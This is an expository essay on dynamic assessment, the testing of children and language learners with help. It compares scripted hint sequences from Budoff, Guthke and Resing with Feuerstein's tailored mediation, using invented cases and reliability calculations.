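# Standardized and clinician-tailored hints in dynamic assessment

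## What dynamic assessment is and how examiners differ over giving help

Dynamic assessment is a kind of testing in which the examiner helps the test-taker and counts the response to that help as part of the result. Psychologists, speech therapists and teachers use it, mostly with children who do badly on ordinary tests and with people learning a second language. They think a score earned without help leaves out useful information, but they have never agreed on whether the examiner should follow a script when helping.

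An invented example with two children illustrates the disagreement. An examiner lays out a row of beads (red, red, blue, red, red) and asks each child to pick the card with the colour that comes next. Maya picks red and Tom picks green. Maya has matched her card to the last bead and ignored the rest of the row. This is a common mistake, and the examiner has four hints ready for it: have another look; look at the whole row; say the colours aloud from the beginning; and last, the answer itself with an explanation. Maya gets the answer on the second hint. Tom is still wrong after the third, although he knew all along that blue came next. Blue was the right card on the previous item, and he thinks he can't use it again because in a game he plays at home each card can be played only once. The people who wrote the hints didn't anticipate this, so each hint tells him something he already knows,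 and his record is the same as that of a child who needed to be told the answer.

An examiner who was free to talk to Tom might ask why he had passed over the blue card, learn about the game, tell him that he may use cards again, and see him solve the next five items easily. But she might also not think to ask. Much of the argument in this field is about how many children are like Tom, and how much comparability between scores is worth giving up to find them.

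### Testing with and without help

In a static assessment, such as an intelligence test, the examiner follows a script closely and gives no help beyond the instructions. The examiner may put the child at ease and explain the materials, but regards any further help as a source of error in the score. Elliott, Resing and Beckmann (2018), in *Dynamic assessment*, a review of the method's record in education, point out that reading such a score as the child's current ability assumes that the child understands the task and is in a position to do his or her best. Some children give up after one failure, have never met this sort of material, or find the unfamiliar adult frightening, and the script leaves the examiner little to do about these problems.

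In a dynamic assessment, the examiner gives help or teaching as part of the procedure and records what the child does with it. This help is called mediation. James Lantolf and Matthew Poehner, applied linguists at Pennsylvania State University, give prompts, hints and leading questions as examples in *Dynamic assessment of L2 development*, their 2004 article on second-language (L2) learners. Demonstrations and explanations also count. A test is dynamic because of how the examiner gives it, and Poehner argues in his book *Dynamic Assessment* (2008) that an examiner can give any test either dynamically or statically, meaning without help.

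Some writers also split the field by purpose. Elliott and colleagues reserve "dynamic testing" for work that adds help in order to measure reasoning better, and "dynamic assessment" for work mainly concerned with the teaching that follows, though they acknowledge that the literature often conflates the two. Poehner uses one name for both because even a single session with help can change the learner. Any such change makes the measurement hard to repeat.

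Most of this work traces its theory to Lev Vygotsky, a psychologist active in the Soviet Union in the 1920s and early 1930s, and to his idea of the zone of proximal development, the gap between what a person can do alone and what the same person can do with help. Vygotsky reasoned that solo performance shows only fully formed abilities. Poehner (2023), in *A bridge too far*, recalls his image of a gardener who must consider the buds as well as the fruit. Poehner, Davin and Lantolf, in their 2016 encyclopedia chapter *Dynamic Assessment*, stress that the size of the gap varies independently of the solo score. Two children with the same solo score may do very differently with help, so an examiner who wants to know how they do with help has to test it. As far as Poehner, Davin and Lantolf know, Vygotsky never used the term "dynamic assessment". They suspect it comes from his colleague Alexander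 Luria, who in 1961 described using help to tell apart children who did badly at school because of a biological disability, a learning difficulty, or a difference of language and culture.

### Scripted and tailored help

Vygotsky's successors interpreted him in different ways, and Lantolf and Poehner's 2004 article gave the two main interpretations the names still used for them. In interventionist assessment, the designer writes the help in advance and every examiner delivers it in the same way to everyone. In interactionist assessment, the examiner chooses the help during the session to suit the individual. Poehner and colleagues explain that interactionist examiners still follow a general policy of starting with vague help and becoming more explicit only as the learner's responses require it. But the wording is not scripted, and the examiner adapts the help to the learner's questions and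 mistakes.

With a script, an examiner can count hints, compare children or groups, and run ordinary statistics on the results. An interactionist examiner can explore a learner's difficulties without keeping to a script, but has to report what kind of help the learner needed as well as how much, so the result is more a description than a number. Poehner notes that interactionist researchers therefore tend to support their claims with accumulated case studies, and that some, including Reuven Feuerstein, reject standardization on principle.

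*Prevailing Models of Dynamic Assessment*, a chapter by Poehner (2008) in the same book, opens with a classroom scene that illustrates the dilemma clearly. A language teacher is walking around the room with a set of prepared hints when she reaches a pair of students who are stuck on something she had not foreseen. If this is a lesson, nearly everyone agrees that she should drop the hints and help them. If it is a test, some people think she should not be talking to the students at all, and even advocates of dynamic assessment disagree over whether she should keep to her plan. Someone whose only aim is the students' development may think it unethical to hold back help that would probably work, while someone who has to place three hundred applicants in language courses needs their results to be comparable. Poehner openly favours the interactionist side, which may colour his account of the other,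 but he grants that scripted procedures suit large numbers and institutions that expect a score.

The most pointed objection from the scripted side came from Milton Budoff, an American psychologist who gave children standard training between two tests. He argued that when the tester improvises, it is hard to separate what the tester contributes to an answer from what the student understands. Tom's examiner did nothing suspicious when she told him that he could use the blue card again. But if she had been working with Maya and had rested her finger for a moment on the blue bead, Maya's next answer would have been right partly because of the examiner.

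When the examiner gives help is a separate question from who decides what help to give. In a 2002 review, Robert Sternberg and Elena Grigorenko named two formats. In the sandwich format, the examiner gives a test, teaches, and then gives a second test, so the scores before and after teaching can be compared. In the cake format, the examiner gives help during the test itself, usually after each failed item, which takes less time and helps learners as soon as they have difficulty. Budoff used the sandwich format. Ann Brown in the United States and Jürgen Guthke in Leipzig used the cake format, with a fixed sequence of hints after each mistake. An examiner can improvise in either format, although teaching a whole group at once between the two tests tends to push everyone towards the same lesson.

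### Three degrees of freedom

One kind of procedure falls between the two labels, so it helps to sort procedures by how much the examiner may decide during the assessment.

With fixed help, everyone gets the same content in the same order. The examiner decides nothing except whether an answer is right.

When a fixed rule determines the help, the designer writes several sets of hints and matches them to particular mistakes. Poehner describes a computer program of this kind, which Randall and Urbanski built for university students of Spanish. Students fill the gap in a sentence meaning "You ____ well after exercising" with the right future form of *dormir* (to sleep). After a first wrong answer, the program gives a general prompt to check it. After that, the help depends on the error. A student who chose *dormirá* ("he or she will sleep") gets a prompt about the subject of the sentence, while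 a student who chose the non-existent form *duermirás* gets help that leads back to how *dormir* is conjugated. The help is contingent, meaning that its content depends on what the learner has just done, but the same mistake always leads to the same hint, whoever is running the session.

With freely chosen help, the examiner decides what to say based on everything that has happened in the session, including things nobody listed beforehand.

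A fixed ladder of hints is easy to confuse with tailored help because the examiner stops when the learner succeeds, so learners receive different amounts of help. Poehner notes that the content of the hints is standard, so learners can differ only in how many they use. Maya used two hints and Tom used all four, and the second hint was the same sentence for both. Anyone who compares learners by counting hints assumes that they need the same help in different amounts. That assumption is reasonable for Maya, and probably for most children who fail the bead item, but it is false for Tom, and an examiner could not tell this from his hint count.

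A rule would have done better only if its writer had already met a child like Tom. Otherwise, a rule-writer looking at a green card would probably guess that the child had muddled the colours, and would send him off to practise them. Designers can improve a script by trying it on children and writing down the surprises. After meeting Tom's problem, for example, a designer can add a line to the instructions saying that cards may go down more than once. But the change helps only later children, and there is no obvious point at which the list of surprises is complete.

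### Reproducibility and sensitivity

Two properties are at stake here. Reproducibility is how far a result stays the same when another examiner, or another run, repeats the procedure. Sensitivity is how much of an ability that is present the procedure brings out. (Clinicians use "diagnostic sensitivity" for something narrower, the share of true cases that a diagnostic test catches. A test that brings out little of a healthy child's ability will tend to look good on that measure, because it flags nearly everyone.)

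Tom's scripted session is highly reproducible, since any examiner who read him the four hints would record four. It is also insensitive, because it misses an ability he clearly has. When examiners improvise, one may discover the card game and another may not, so his result depends on who tests him.

Sensitivity is the harder of the two to measure, because nobody has an independent record of the ability the test is meant to find. A higher score after help is weak evidence on its own because, as Budoff objected, the score also rises when the examiner does the child's thinking. Researchers have to rely on indirect signs, such as whether the child can later solve similar problems alone, or how he does at school.

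Reproducibility has a standard measure. It comes from generalizability theory, a branch of test theory that divides the error in a score according to where it comes from. NCME's *An Overview of Generalizability Theory* (2025), a set of teaching slides from the National Council on Measurement in Education in the United States, gives the formula for people who answer a sample of test items. With examiners in the place of items, and one group of people whom n examiners test, it reads:

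dependability = Vp / (Vp + (Ve + Vr)/n)

Vp is the variance between people in the average score each would get over all the examiners who might have tested them. Ve is the variance between examiners, since some get higher scores from every child than others do. Vr is the remaining variance, which includes chance, off days, and any tendency of a particular examiner to do well with particular children, such as shy ones. Averaging over n examiners divides the two error terms, Ve and Vr, by n. The result, between 0 and 1, is the share of the variance in scores that reflects differences between the people tested.

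As an example with invented numbers, suppose tailored help spreads children's scores out more than scripted help does (a Vp of 6 against 4) and examiners who improvise also differ more from one another.

| Procedure (invented figures) | Vp | Ve | Vr | One examiner | Two examiners | Four examiners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored help | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Scripted help | 4 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

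With one examiner, the dependability of scores from tailored help is 6/(6 + 6), or 0.50. With two, it is 6/(6 + 3), or 0.67, the same as scripted help with one examiner, 4/(4 + 2). On these figures, tailored help always needs twice as many examiners to be equally dependable. A clinic could therefore, in principle, use the flexible procedure and still get a dependable score if it paid for a second skilled examiner's time. Tailored help benefits here from the wider spread between children. If its Vp were 4 instead of 6, its dependability with one examiner would be 0.40.

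How much the examiners' differences matter depends on how the score is used. If one examiner sees every child and the score is used only to rank the children, a generous examiner raises every score equally and Ve drops out. NCME calls the remaining error the relative error. The corresponding figures for one examiner are then nearly the same, at 6/9 (0.67) for tailored help and 4/5.8 (0.69) for scripted help. But for a school that sends children to different psychologists and then applies a fixed cut-off for extra support, the relevant figure is 0.50.

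The formula does not measure sensitivity, so a larger Vp does not mean that a procedure is more sensitive. A procedure that misses the same children every time can still score very well. Tom's four hints would enter the calculation as a stable fact about Tom, because his average over all possible examiners using that script is four. NCME's slides give a related example of a writing test with three prompts and two raters. The score's dependability is 0.68 if it is meant to represent how well people write on prompts in general, but the same data give 0.86 if it only has to represent how well they write on those three prompts. A scripted procedure gets its high figure under the second interpretation. The 0.67 in the table is agreement between examiners who use one particular list of hints, and another designer's list might put the children in a different order.

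A more ordinary assumption is that the examiners resemble a random draw from the people who would really do the testing. Two enthusiastic colleagues of the inventor would not meet it. A study also needs more than one examiner. With only one, nobody can estimate how much examiners vary, and part of the examiner's effect gets mixed up with the differences between the children. The slides call this "the problem of one." It is a statistical form of Budoff's complaint, and it applies to any study in which one gifted clinician reports remarkable results with improvised help.

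The most serious difficulty is specific to dynamic assessment. The formula holds only if a second examiner can measure the same thing as the first, but the first examiner has been teaching. By the time Tom reaches the second examiner, he knows that he can use a card twice, and Maya has learnt to look along the whole row. Poehner observes that specialists in static testing treat learning during a test as a defect, because it changes the trait they want to measure. In dynamic assessment, the examiner hopes for that learning. The more effective the help, the less sense it makes to average the two sessions, so nobody could obtain the 0.67 for two tailored examiners simply by testing each child twice. Scripted help has the same problem, because standard hints also teach, but it has less need of a second session.

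Researchers can get around part of this. They can have half the children meet examiner A first and the other half examiner B, which separates the average effect of learning from the difference between the examiners, but doesn't account for some children learning more than others from the first session. They can randomly assign each child to one examiner for a single session and compare the groups. This gives an estimate of Ve without any repeated teaching, but it can't separate the remainder from the real differences between children. Or they can have a second person score a recording of the first session, which is the easiest check but covers only the scoring. Two people who watch the same video of Tom will probably agree about what he did after the examiner asked him about the blue card, but that doesn't show that either of them would have asked.

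## Scripted help: retesting after training and fixed sequences of hints

According to Poehner, Milton Budoff ran the earliest dynamic assessments outside the Soviet Union. He stayed closer to ordinary testing than most people who followed him. He was worried about children from poor families, whose low scores on intelligence tests might reflect either low ability or unfamiliarity with the problems. So he showed the children how such problems work and then tested them again.

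### Budoff's test, coaching and retest

Budoff used well-established tests, mainly Kohs's block design test and Raven's Progressive Matrices. In Kohs's test, a child copies a printed pattern with coloured blocks. In Raven's, the child picks the missing piece of a design.

Budoff, Corman and Gimon (1976), in *An Educational Test of Learning Potential Assessment with Spanish-Speaking Youth*, describe the coaching for the matrices. It took one 45-minute group session. The trainer projected practice problems onto a blackboard, none of them from the test, and each child had a booklet of the same problems. The first ones used familiar pictures, such as an American flag with a piece missing, and later ones used geometric designs. The hardest type was double classification, in which the missing piece has to match the design on two features, such as shape and shading. While developing the session,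 the researchers had noticed that children could easily work out one feature but often forgot it while working out the other. So the children had to draw the missing piece, one feature at a time, before they looked at the six possible answers. After some practice, many could do these problems in their heads.

Budoff then sorted children by their two scores. High scorers did well on the first test. Gainers did badly at first and improved after the coaching. Nongainers did badly both times. Budoff wanted to tell gainers from nongainers, since both would have scored low on an ordinary test.

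Tom, the boy who thought he couldn't play the blue card twice, might well do better here than he did with four hints. In 45 minutes of worked examples, a trainer would probably use some card a second time, and Tom would see it. A demonstration shows more than the trainer intends, so a standard lesson can clear up a misunderstanding that nobody foresaw. But Tom would be recorded only as a gainer, and nobody would find out what had helped him.

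Wilma Resing, a psychologist at Leiden University who develops a different kind of scripted test, makes roughly this complaint. Resing (2013), in *Dynamic Testing and Individualized Instruction*, accepts that Budoff's trained pupils progressed more than untrained ones, but doubts that the three labels are enough for a teacher to plan lessons with, since a gain shows that a child learned something but not how. The nongainer label is the most worrying. Poehner points out that Budoff's group never investigated whether a different kind of instruction would have changed the gains, so a nongainer may be unable to learn this material, or may just not have learned it from this lesson.

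The sorting also depends on the difference between two scores, and differences are noisier than the scores themselves. Suppose both tests have the same spread and the same reliability r (the share of the variance in scores that is not chance error), and that the two sets of scores correlate at c. If the chance errors on the two occasions are unrelated, then

reliability of the gain = (r − c) / (1 − c)

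With r = 0.90 and c = 0.80, this comes to 0.10/0.20, or 0.50. Half the variance in gains would then be due to chance, even though each test is quite reliable. Scripting the coaching doesn't reduce this noise, which comes from lucky guesses and good and bad days. Some children near a boundary would be placed in a different group if they took the tests a week later.

### What the retest predicted

Budoff claimed that the score after coaching predicts learning that an IQ score misses. To test this, Budoff and colleagues taught a practical course on electricity, in Spanish, with batteries, bulbs and wires, twice a week for seven weeks. They didn't use school achievement as the measure of learning because children who are struggling in a foreign language get lower scores on achievement tests, as they do on IQ tests.

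The pupils were 54 Spanish-speaking children, aged 6 to 13, at a bilingual school in New England. Most came from families on public assistance. Their average verbal IQ was 81.5 on the vocabulary test in Spanish and 50.6 in English. Before the course, they took the matrices test, were coached, and took it again. Their average score rose from 21.2 to 25.1, about half a standard deviation. The study had no uncoached group, so some of that rise may come from seeing the test a second time.

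After the course, the researchers scored the children in four ways: on real circuits mounted on pegboards, on diagrams of circuits, on how well they described a circuit, and on how well they explained why a bulb would or wouldn't light. They then ran a regression for each score with eight predictors, four of which appear below. Each standardized coefficient gives the change in the electricity score, in standard deviations, that goes with a rise of one standard deviation in the predictor when the others stay the same. Asterisks mark statistically significant coefficients.

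| Score after the course | Matrices after coaching | Performance IQ | Spanish vocabulary | Electricity score before the course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pegboards | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.46* |
| Diagrams | 0.39* | −0.03 | −0.04 | 0.35* |
| Describing | 0.14 | −0.03 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| Explaining | 0.24 | 0.00 | −0.11 | 0.09 |

The coached matrices score predicted one of the four outcomes, the diagrams. Performance IQ and Spanish vocabulary didn't predict any, and neither did the matrices score from before the coaching, which the researchers tested in separate regressions. Budoff and colleagues conclude that coached scores were the better predictors.

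I think the table supports a weaker claim. Performance IQ has a coefficient of 0.35 for the pegboards, nearly as large as the 0.39 the argument depends on. It misses significance because its estimate is less precise, which is unsurprising with 54 children and several overlapping measures of ability in one equation. The researchers also didn't put the matrices scores from before and after coaching into the same equation, which they would need to do to show that coaching added information to the first score. They explain the failure on the pegboards by saying that nearly everyone had mastered them, and the spread of scores did shrink from 7.0 to 3.1. But the children's electricity score from before the course still predicted the pegboard result, so some of the remaining variation was predictable.

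Budoff and colleagues also recount two earlier studies. In 1974, 188 Spanish-speaking children averaged the 25th percentile for their age on the matrices before coaching and the 67th after it. The gain is large, but the percentiles compare them with children who took the test without coaching and might also have improved with it. In a more persuasive 1971 study, Budoff and two other colleagues taught the electricity course to pupils in ordinary classes and to pupils in special classes, whom schools then labelled "educable mentally retarded". Learning potential results distinguished the pupils who did well after the course from those who didn't, but the type of class did not. The special-class pupils were still worse at giving reasons for their correct answers, as one would expect from their IQ scores.

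*Learning Potential and Institutional Discharge Status* (Budoff, 1972) also followed up young adults who had taken the block design procedure in an institution in the early 1960s, and found a strong association between learning potential and whether they had since been discharged. This is suggestive at best, because discharge depends on much besides reasoning, including whether the person has a family to go to.

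### Guthke's five hints

Jürgen Guthke's group in Leipzig moved the help into the test itself. In early versions, the examiner asked anyone who got an item wrong to think again and, if that failed, showed the solution. The later Leipzig Learning Test has five standard hints. Poehner illustrates them with a language aptitude item that pairs shapes with words from an invented language.

| Row | Shapes | Words |
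|---|---|---|
| 1 | a circle | blo |
| 2 | a square | ski |
| 3 | a square, then a triangle beside it | ski gadu la |
| 4 | a triangle and a square, one above the other | ski gadu vep |
| 5 | a triangle, then a square beside it | ? |

Row 2 shows that *ski* means square. Rows 3 and 4 contain the same two shapes, and only the last word changes, so *gadu* must mean triangle and the last word must describe the arrangement. *La* means side by side and *vep* means one above the other. In row 3, the square and its word both come first. Row 5 starts with the triangle, so the answer is *gadu ski la*.

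After each wrong answer, the examiner says that it is not correct and gives the next hint:

1. Think about it once again.
2. Think about which rows matter most for the one you are completing.
3. Let's look at rows three and four.
4. Let's look at rows three and four, and at how the positions of the shapes and the words differ.
5. The answer is *gadu ski la*, with an explanation of each word.

The same five steps serve for every item, although the items get harder.

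A learner who answers *gadu ski vep* has chosen the wrong word for the arrangement, and hints 3 and 4 direct her to the right rows. A learner who answers *ski gadu la* has the right words in the wrong order. Comparing rows three and four doesn't help him much because *ski gadu* comes first in both, so he needs to compare rows three and five. A learner who answers *gadu blo la* has confused the circle with the square, and hints 3 and 4 direct her away from the two rows that would correct her mistake. This sequence of hints suits the first mistake much better than the other two, though all three learners may well finish the item with similar hint counts.

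Guthke's group partly remedies this by reporting a profile alongside the score. The score is based on the number of hints and the time taken. The profile records the kinds of mistake the learner made, such as forgetting which word went with which shape or losing track in longer sequences, and the kinds of help that worked. Suppose Lena forgets a word on three items and corrects herself each time the examiner asks her to think again, while Jonas solves two items alone and needs three hints on the longest one. Both have used three hints, but Lena's profile would show memory slips that she can correct herself, and Jonas's would show trouble with long sequences, so a teacher would help them in different ways.

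In the Leipzig procedure, a teacher then acts on the profile, working with individuals or groups. Afterwards the learners take a parallel version of the test, again with hints. Guthke does not expect them to manage it alone, but he counts it as development if they need fewer and less explicit hints.

Guessing is a problem for any count of hints. If Maya and Tom's bead item came with four colours of card, a child who picked at random without repeating a card would be equally likely to need zero, one, two or three hints, an average of one and a half. Maya needed more than that even though she was thinking about the problem. For this reason, the examiner in one variant of the Leipzig test asks the child for the rule after each correct answer.

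Jerry Carlson and Karl Heinz Wiedl, a colleague of Guthke's, took such questioning further in a procedure they called testing-the-limits. The examiner makes standard requests after both right and wrong answers. Some ask the learner to think aloud, so that the examiner can see where the trouble starts. Others ask why the chosen answer is right and the alternatives wrong, which is meant to change how the learner tackles the problem. Poehner reports a consistent finding that people who usually do badly on static tests improve more from talking through their reasoning than those who already do well. Carlson and Wiedl attributed much poor performance to a bad start on the problem, wandering attention and frustration. Of all the scripted procedures, this one would be the most likely to reveal what Tom is getting wrong, because he can answer the standard questions in his own words. Asked why the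 blue card is wrong, he would probably say that it has already been used.

### Graduated prompting

Ann Brown, Joseph Campione and Roberta Ferrara also gave hints in a fixed order, in reading and mathematics as well as reasoning. They started with vague hints because their definition of intelligence, as Resing quotes it, includes "the ability to profit from incomplete instruction" and the ability to carry old learning over to new situations. A vague hint is very incomplete instruction, and each later hint fills in more. The point at which a child stops needing hints therefore shows how incomplete the instruction could be and still be enough. Resing traces a similar idea to the psychologist Otto Selz, who in 1935 wrote of giving the least help that would lead to a solution.

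To write such a ladder, a designer works out what a person must notice to solve the problem and turns each step into a hint. For example, a child might be asked for the next two letters in the invented series A M B N C O. The child must see that two series alternate, that each moves forward one letter at a time, and that the next letters are therefore D and P. The tester might first tell the child to look for a pattern, and then to cover every second letter and look at what is left. The third hint might be "A, B, C, so what comes next?" The fourth might be to do the same with the covered letters, and the last might be the answer with an explanation.

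The examiner keeps giving problems of this kind, with hints when needed, until the child reaches a learning criterion, such as solving two problems in a row without help. The score is the total number of hints given. A child who needs 4, 2, 1, 0 and 0 hints on successive problems scores 7. A child who needs 5, 0 and 0 scores 5 and counts as the more efficient learner, even though the examiner had to tell him the first answer.

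The examiner then moves to different problems. Brown and her colleagues distinguished several distances of transfer, which the letter series can illustrate. For example, a child might have learned series in which both strands move forward and series in which each strand repeats one letter.

- Near transfer puts familiar rules together in a new way. In A K B K C K, one strand moves forward and the other repeats, so D and K come next.
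- Far transfer adds a related rule that the child hasn't met. In A Z B Y C X, one strand runs backwards, so D and W come next.
- Very far transfer is more complex again. A Z K B Y K C X K has three strands, one of each sort, and continues with D, W and K.

The examiner still gives hints on these problems when the child gets stuck. Poehner regards this as the main advance on Budoff's design, where the help stops before the final test. The hints let an examiner see small differences among children who would all fail a far transfer problem without help. Each child's result covers both how quickly the child learned the original rules and how far the child could transfer them.

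Poehner objects that Brown and her colleagues care too much about efficiency. He borrows an image from the psychologist Daniil Elkonin, who distinguished measuring how fast a train travels along finished track from helping someone lay new track. Someone deciding which children need extra teaching in reading might reply that they want to know how efficiently each child learns.

### What a count of hints is worth

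Resing states that both the number of prompts children need and their scores after training predict later school success well, citing earlier reviews by other researchers. This is the main empirical claim for hint counts, but it leaves open how much they add when the school already has an IQ score. Children who need few hints probably tend to have higher IQs, so a hint count could predict school marks well and still add little to what the school already knows. To find out, a researcher has to put both measures into one equation and see whether the prediction improves. Budoff and colleagues would also object to using school success as the yardstick, since they built their electricity course to avoid it.

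A child's total number of prompts can also hide the most useful part of the record, which is how the need for help changed during the session. In a 2009 study, Resing and her colleagues gave 54 indigenous Dutch children and 55 children from ethnic minorities, about seven and a half years old on average, tasks that involved putting objects in order. If a child in the trained group couldn't solve one alone, the experimenter gave as few prompts as possible from a fixed set, and recorded every step the child took. The minority children needed more prompts at the start but progressively fewer later, and they changed their strategies the most. Someone who saw only their total might conclude that they were slower learners, even though much of that total came from the beginning of the session.

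Adding up hints also gives each one the same value. Suppose one child needs two hints on each of two items, and another needs none on the first and three on the second. Their totals are 4 and 3, so the second child looks better. But if the third hint gives away most of the solution, a designer could reasonably count three hints as 6, while still counting one as 1 and two as 2. The totals are then 4 and 6, and the first child looks better. The children's records don't provide enough information to choose between these values. If one child needs at least as many hints as another on every item, her total can't be lower whatever the values, provided that each extra hint adds to the total. For most other pairs, the ranking depends partly on the values the designer chose.

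Designers can look for uneven steps by trying the ladder out. Suppose 100 children fail an item, and 10 of them solve it after the first hint, 60 of the remaining 90 after the second, and 3 of the remaining 30 after the third. The second hint provides most of the help, so the difference between needing one hint and needing two means far more than the difference between needing two and needing three. The third hint may be a poor one, or the 30 children still stuck may have a difficulty that no hint on the list addresses.

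### Learners the hints do not fit

Tom's four hints were not a sign of slow learning, and a high count for the learner who wrote *gadu blo la* would not be one either. One of Resing's own studies suggests that such learners are not rare. In 2011, she and Julian Elliott used an electronic console to test 77 children aged seven to nine on completing series of figures. One group had two training sessions with graduated prompts, and the control group had none. The trained children did clearly better afterwards and used less trial and error. A significant proportion adopted the strategies that the researchers had identified as best, but a sizeable minority still approached the problems in their own ways. Some of those children may not have learned the recommended method yet. Others may have had a workable method that the prompts didn't build on, and a hint count alone could not distinguish the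 two groups.

Resing's defence is that graduated prompting is "as adaptive as possible" while keeping to a standard protocol. The examiner gives only the help a child needs, and the prompts include general ones about how to approach a problem as well as specific ones about its content, so they cover more kinds of difficulty than a list of clues would. She also thinks testing without a protocol is worse, because researchers can't interpret the results with any confidence, the scores may not hold up on retesting, and it is hard to give parents or teachers clear and objective information. Budoff made much the same complaint about Feuerstein's tailored method.

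I find the argument about comparability convincing and the one about adaptivity less so, because a child's answers determine how many hints are given but not which sequence they come from. The extra material that some scripted procedures collect (Guthke's error profile, Carlson and Wiedl's questions, Resing's record of every step) does partly answer the objection. It lets an examiner record a difficulty that nobody anticipated, such as the one behind Tom's remark about the blue card, even though the script forbids her to act on it at the time.

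Someone then has to use this information. In Guthke's procedure, a teacher works on the recorded difficulties before the learners are tested again, so Tom would get his explanation, though late. Carlson and Wiedl usually passed on their results with recommendations and left the teaching to others. Budoff's group reported the scores to school officials and had no follow-up teaching programme.

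## Tailored help: Feuerstein's Learning Potential Assessment Device

Reuven Feuerstein, an Israeli psychologist, wanted examiners to act on whatever they noticed. If a child explained his mistake with a remark about a blue card, the examiner should respond to that remark immediately, even though no other child would get the same help. Feuerstein built this freedom into a set of tests called the Learning Potential Assessment Device, which became the best-known example of interactionist assessment.

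### Why Feuerstein rejected scripts

Feuerstein developed his method while working with immigrant children in Israel, many of whom did very badly on ordinary intelligence tests. He accepted the scores as evidence of how the children performed at the time, but not of what they could learn. The title of his 1979 book about the device, *The Dynamic Assessment of Retarded Performers*, describes the children's performance as retarded, not the children themselves.

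Feuerstein, Falik and Feuerstein explain the theory behind the method, structural cognitive modifiability, in a later chapter, *The Learning Potential Assessment Device*. They hold that people can change how they think throughout their lives if they get the right kind of help. A change is structural if it spreads from one skill to related ones, alters how the person goes on changing, and continues without outside help. Learning the answer to one puzzle wouldn't qualify, but learning to check a puzzle for more than one feature might, if the child then did the same with a map or a sum.

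To find out whether a child can change in this way, an examiner has to try to bring the change about. Feuerstein and colleagues think a uniform procedure hides this capacity for change. They accept that ranking people against norms requires such a procedure, but they don't want to rank anyone.

They object partly to the tests themselves. Designers of ordinary tests want stable scores, so they discard items on which people's results fluctuate. Some of those results may fluctuate because a person's thinking is changing, and the items that detect this would be the most useful for Feuerstein's purpose. The remaining items are often unrelated, so a child who learns why he failed one is no better prepared for the next.

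They also object to the examiner's neutral manner. A child who has often failed at school may decide that the task doesn't matter because the examiner doesn't seem to care about it, and answer at random. Or he may take the neutrality for hostility and become too anxious to think. Feuerstein's examiner therefore asks questions, warns of difficulties, explains, and makes it obvious that she wants the child to succeed.

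Feuerstein and colleagues also object to scripted hints. They consider graduated prompting and Carlson and Wiedl's testing-the-limits too inflexible to detect very small changes, such as a slightly faster answer or a more confident one. This criticism is fair for scores that only count hints, but less so for Guthke's test, whose score also takes time into account.

Immigrants remained important to the method. In their introduction to a collection of papers on dynamic assessment, Lebeer and János (2005) describe an extensive study of Ethiopian immigrants and interpret it as evidence that the immigrants' difficulties in thinking had a cultural origin. Improvement with help can show that a low score underestimated someone, but not, on its own, that culture was the reason, because a person who was anxious or had misunderstood the instructions might improve just as quickly.

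### The mediated learning experience

In Feuerstein's theory, people learn from direct contact with things, as when a child plays with a magnet and finds out what sticks to it. They also learn when another person comes between them and the things, picks out what matters, and helps them make sense of it. An adult might hand the child a coin and a paperclip, ask which one will stick, and then ask what all the things that stick have in common. Feuerstein called this second kind of learning a mediated learning experience, and he described three features essential to it.

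Mediation requires the adult to intend to convey something and the child to respond to it. Feuerstein called this intentionality and reciprocity. If the examiner points out the top row of a puzzle without making sure that the child has taken it in, no mediation has happened, however good the advice was.

The help must also reach beyond the current task, a requirement Feuerstein called transcendence. Feuerstein and colleagues give the example of a puzzle whose pieces differ in colour and shape. If someone accurately describes a piece as "green and black lines", the examiner still leads them towards the general words "colour" and "shape", because later puzzles will have different colours and shapes.

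Finally, the adult conveys why the task matters, which Feuerstein called meaning. The examiner lets the child see that the problem is difficult, worth solving and within his reach, and she shows her pleasure when he solves it.

An examiner who reads hints from a list does not have to do any of this. Feuerstein and colleagues therefore distinguish mediation from coaching, ordinary teaching and testing-the-limits. The boundary is less clear than they suggest, because Budoff's trainers taught children to deal with a puzzle one feature at a time, and a child can use that lesson well beyond the practice problems.

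Feuerstein used the same idea to explain low performance. In his theory, people who have had little mediation learn less from direct contact with the world than people who have had more. Heredity, poverty and schooling also affect development, but they are distant causes, and mediation is the immediate one. Low performance should then improve with more mediation, and an assessment can provide some to see whether it does. Feuerstein and colleagues support this theory with clinical experience. They don't cite any study that separates a lack of mediation from the other disadvantages that tend to accompany it, so a child's improvement with help fits their explanation but also several others.

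### One session on one instrument

The device is a battery of tests from which the examiner chooses. In one, the child finds hidden shapes in a cloud of dots. In others, he memorizes sixteen words or works out the missing numbers in a series. One group of tests, the Set Variations, uses problems like those in Raven's matrices. The examiner works through a sample problem intensively with the child, who then tries a series of related, increasingly hard problems alone.

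Suppose that Sami, an invented thirteen-year-old, gets this sample problem.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | red circle | red square |
| Bottom | blue circle | ? |

He immediately points to a blue circle among the answer choices. The answer is a blue square, so he has the colour right and the shape wrong.

To work out why, the examiner uses a list of what Feuerstein called deficient cognitive functions, meaning thinking habits or skills that are missing, weak or unreliable. The list has three parts, which cover taking in information, working with it, and giving an answer. Sami's mistake could come from a problem in any of these.

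| Where the trouble may lie | What may have happened | How the examiner can check |
|---|---|---|
| Taking in information | Sami didn't look at the top row | Ask him to describe every box |
| Working with it | He looked at everything but used only the colour | Ask how the two red shapes differ, and whether that matters |
| Giving an answer | He worked it out but pointed too fast | Cover the choices and ask what belongs in the gap |

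Sami answers so quickly that the examiner first suspects he didn't look. She asks him to go through the boxes one at a time. "Red, red, blue," he says, and chooses the blue circle again. He has now looked at everything and made the same choice, so she drops that explanation. She asks how the two red shapes differ, and he says at once that one is round and the other has corners. Then she covers the choices and asks what belongs in the gap. "A blue one," he says, and he can't add anything. He evidently hadn't worked out the full answer, so he didn't just point to the wrong picture by accident.

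The examiner now thinks that Sami stops as soon as he has found one thing that fits, so she changes the help. Telling him to look again would not help because he has already seen the shapes. She gives him the words "colour" and "shape", tells him that he has two things to work out, and has him do both before she uncovers the choices. "Blue, and with corners," he says. She shows that she is pleased and asks where else he might need to check two things at once. He suggests buying shoes, which have to be the right size and colour.

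He then works alone. He solves the next problem, in which the pieces differ in size and stripes. A later problem has three features, and he misses one. The examiner asks how he could tell whether he had finished, rather than naming the features for him again, and he decides to count the features before he starts.

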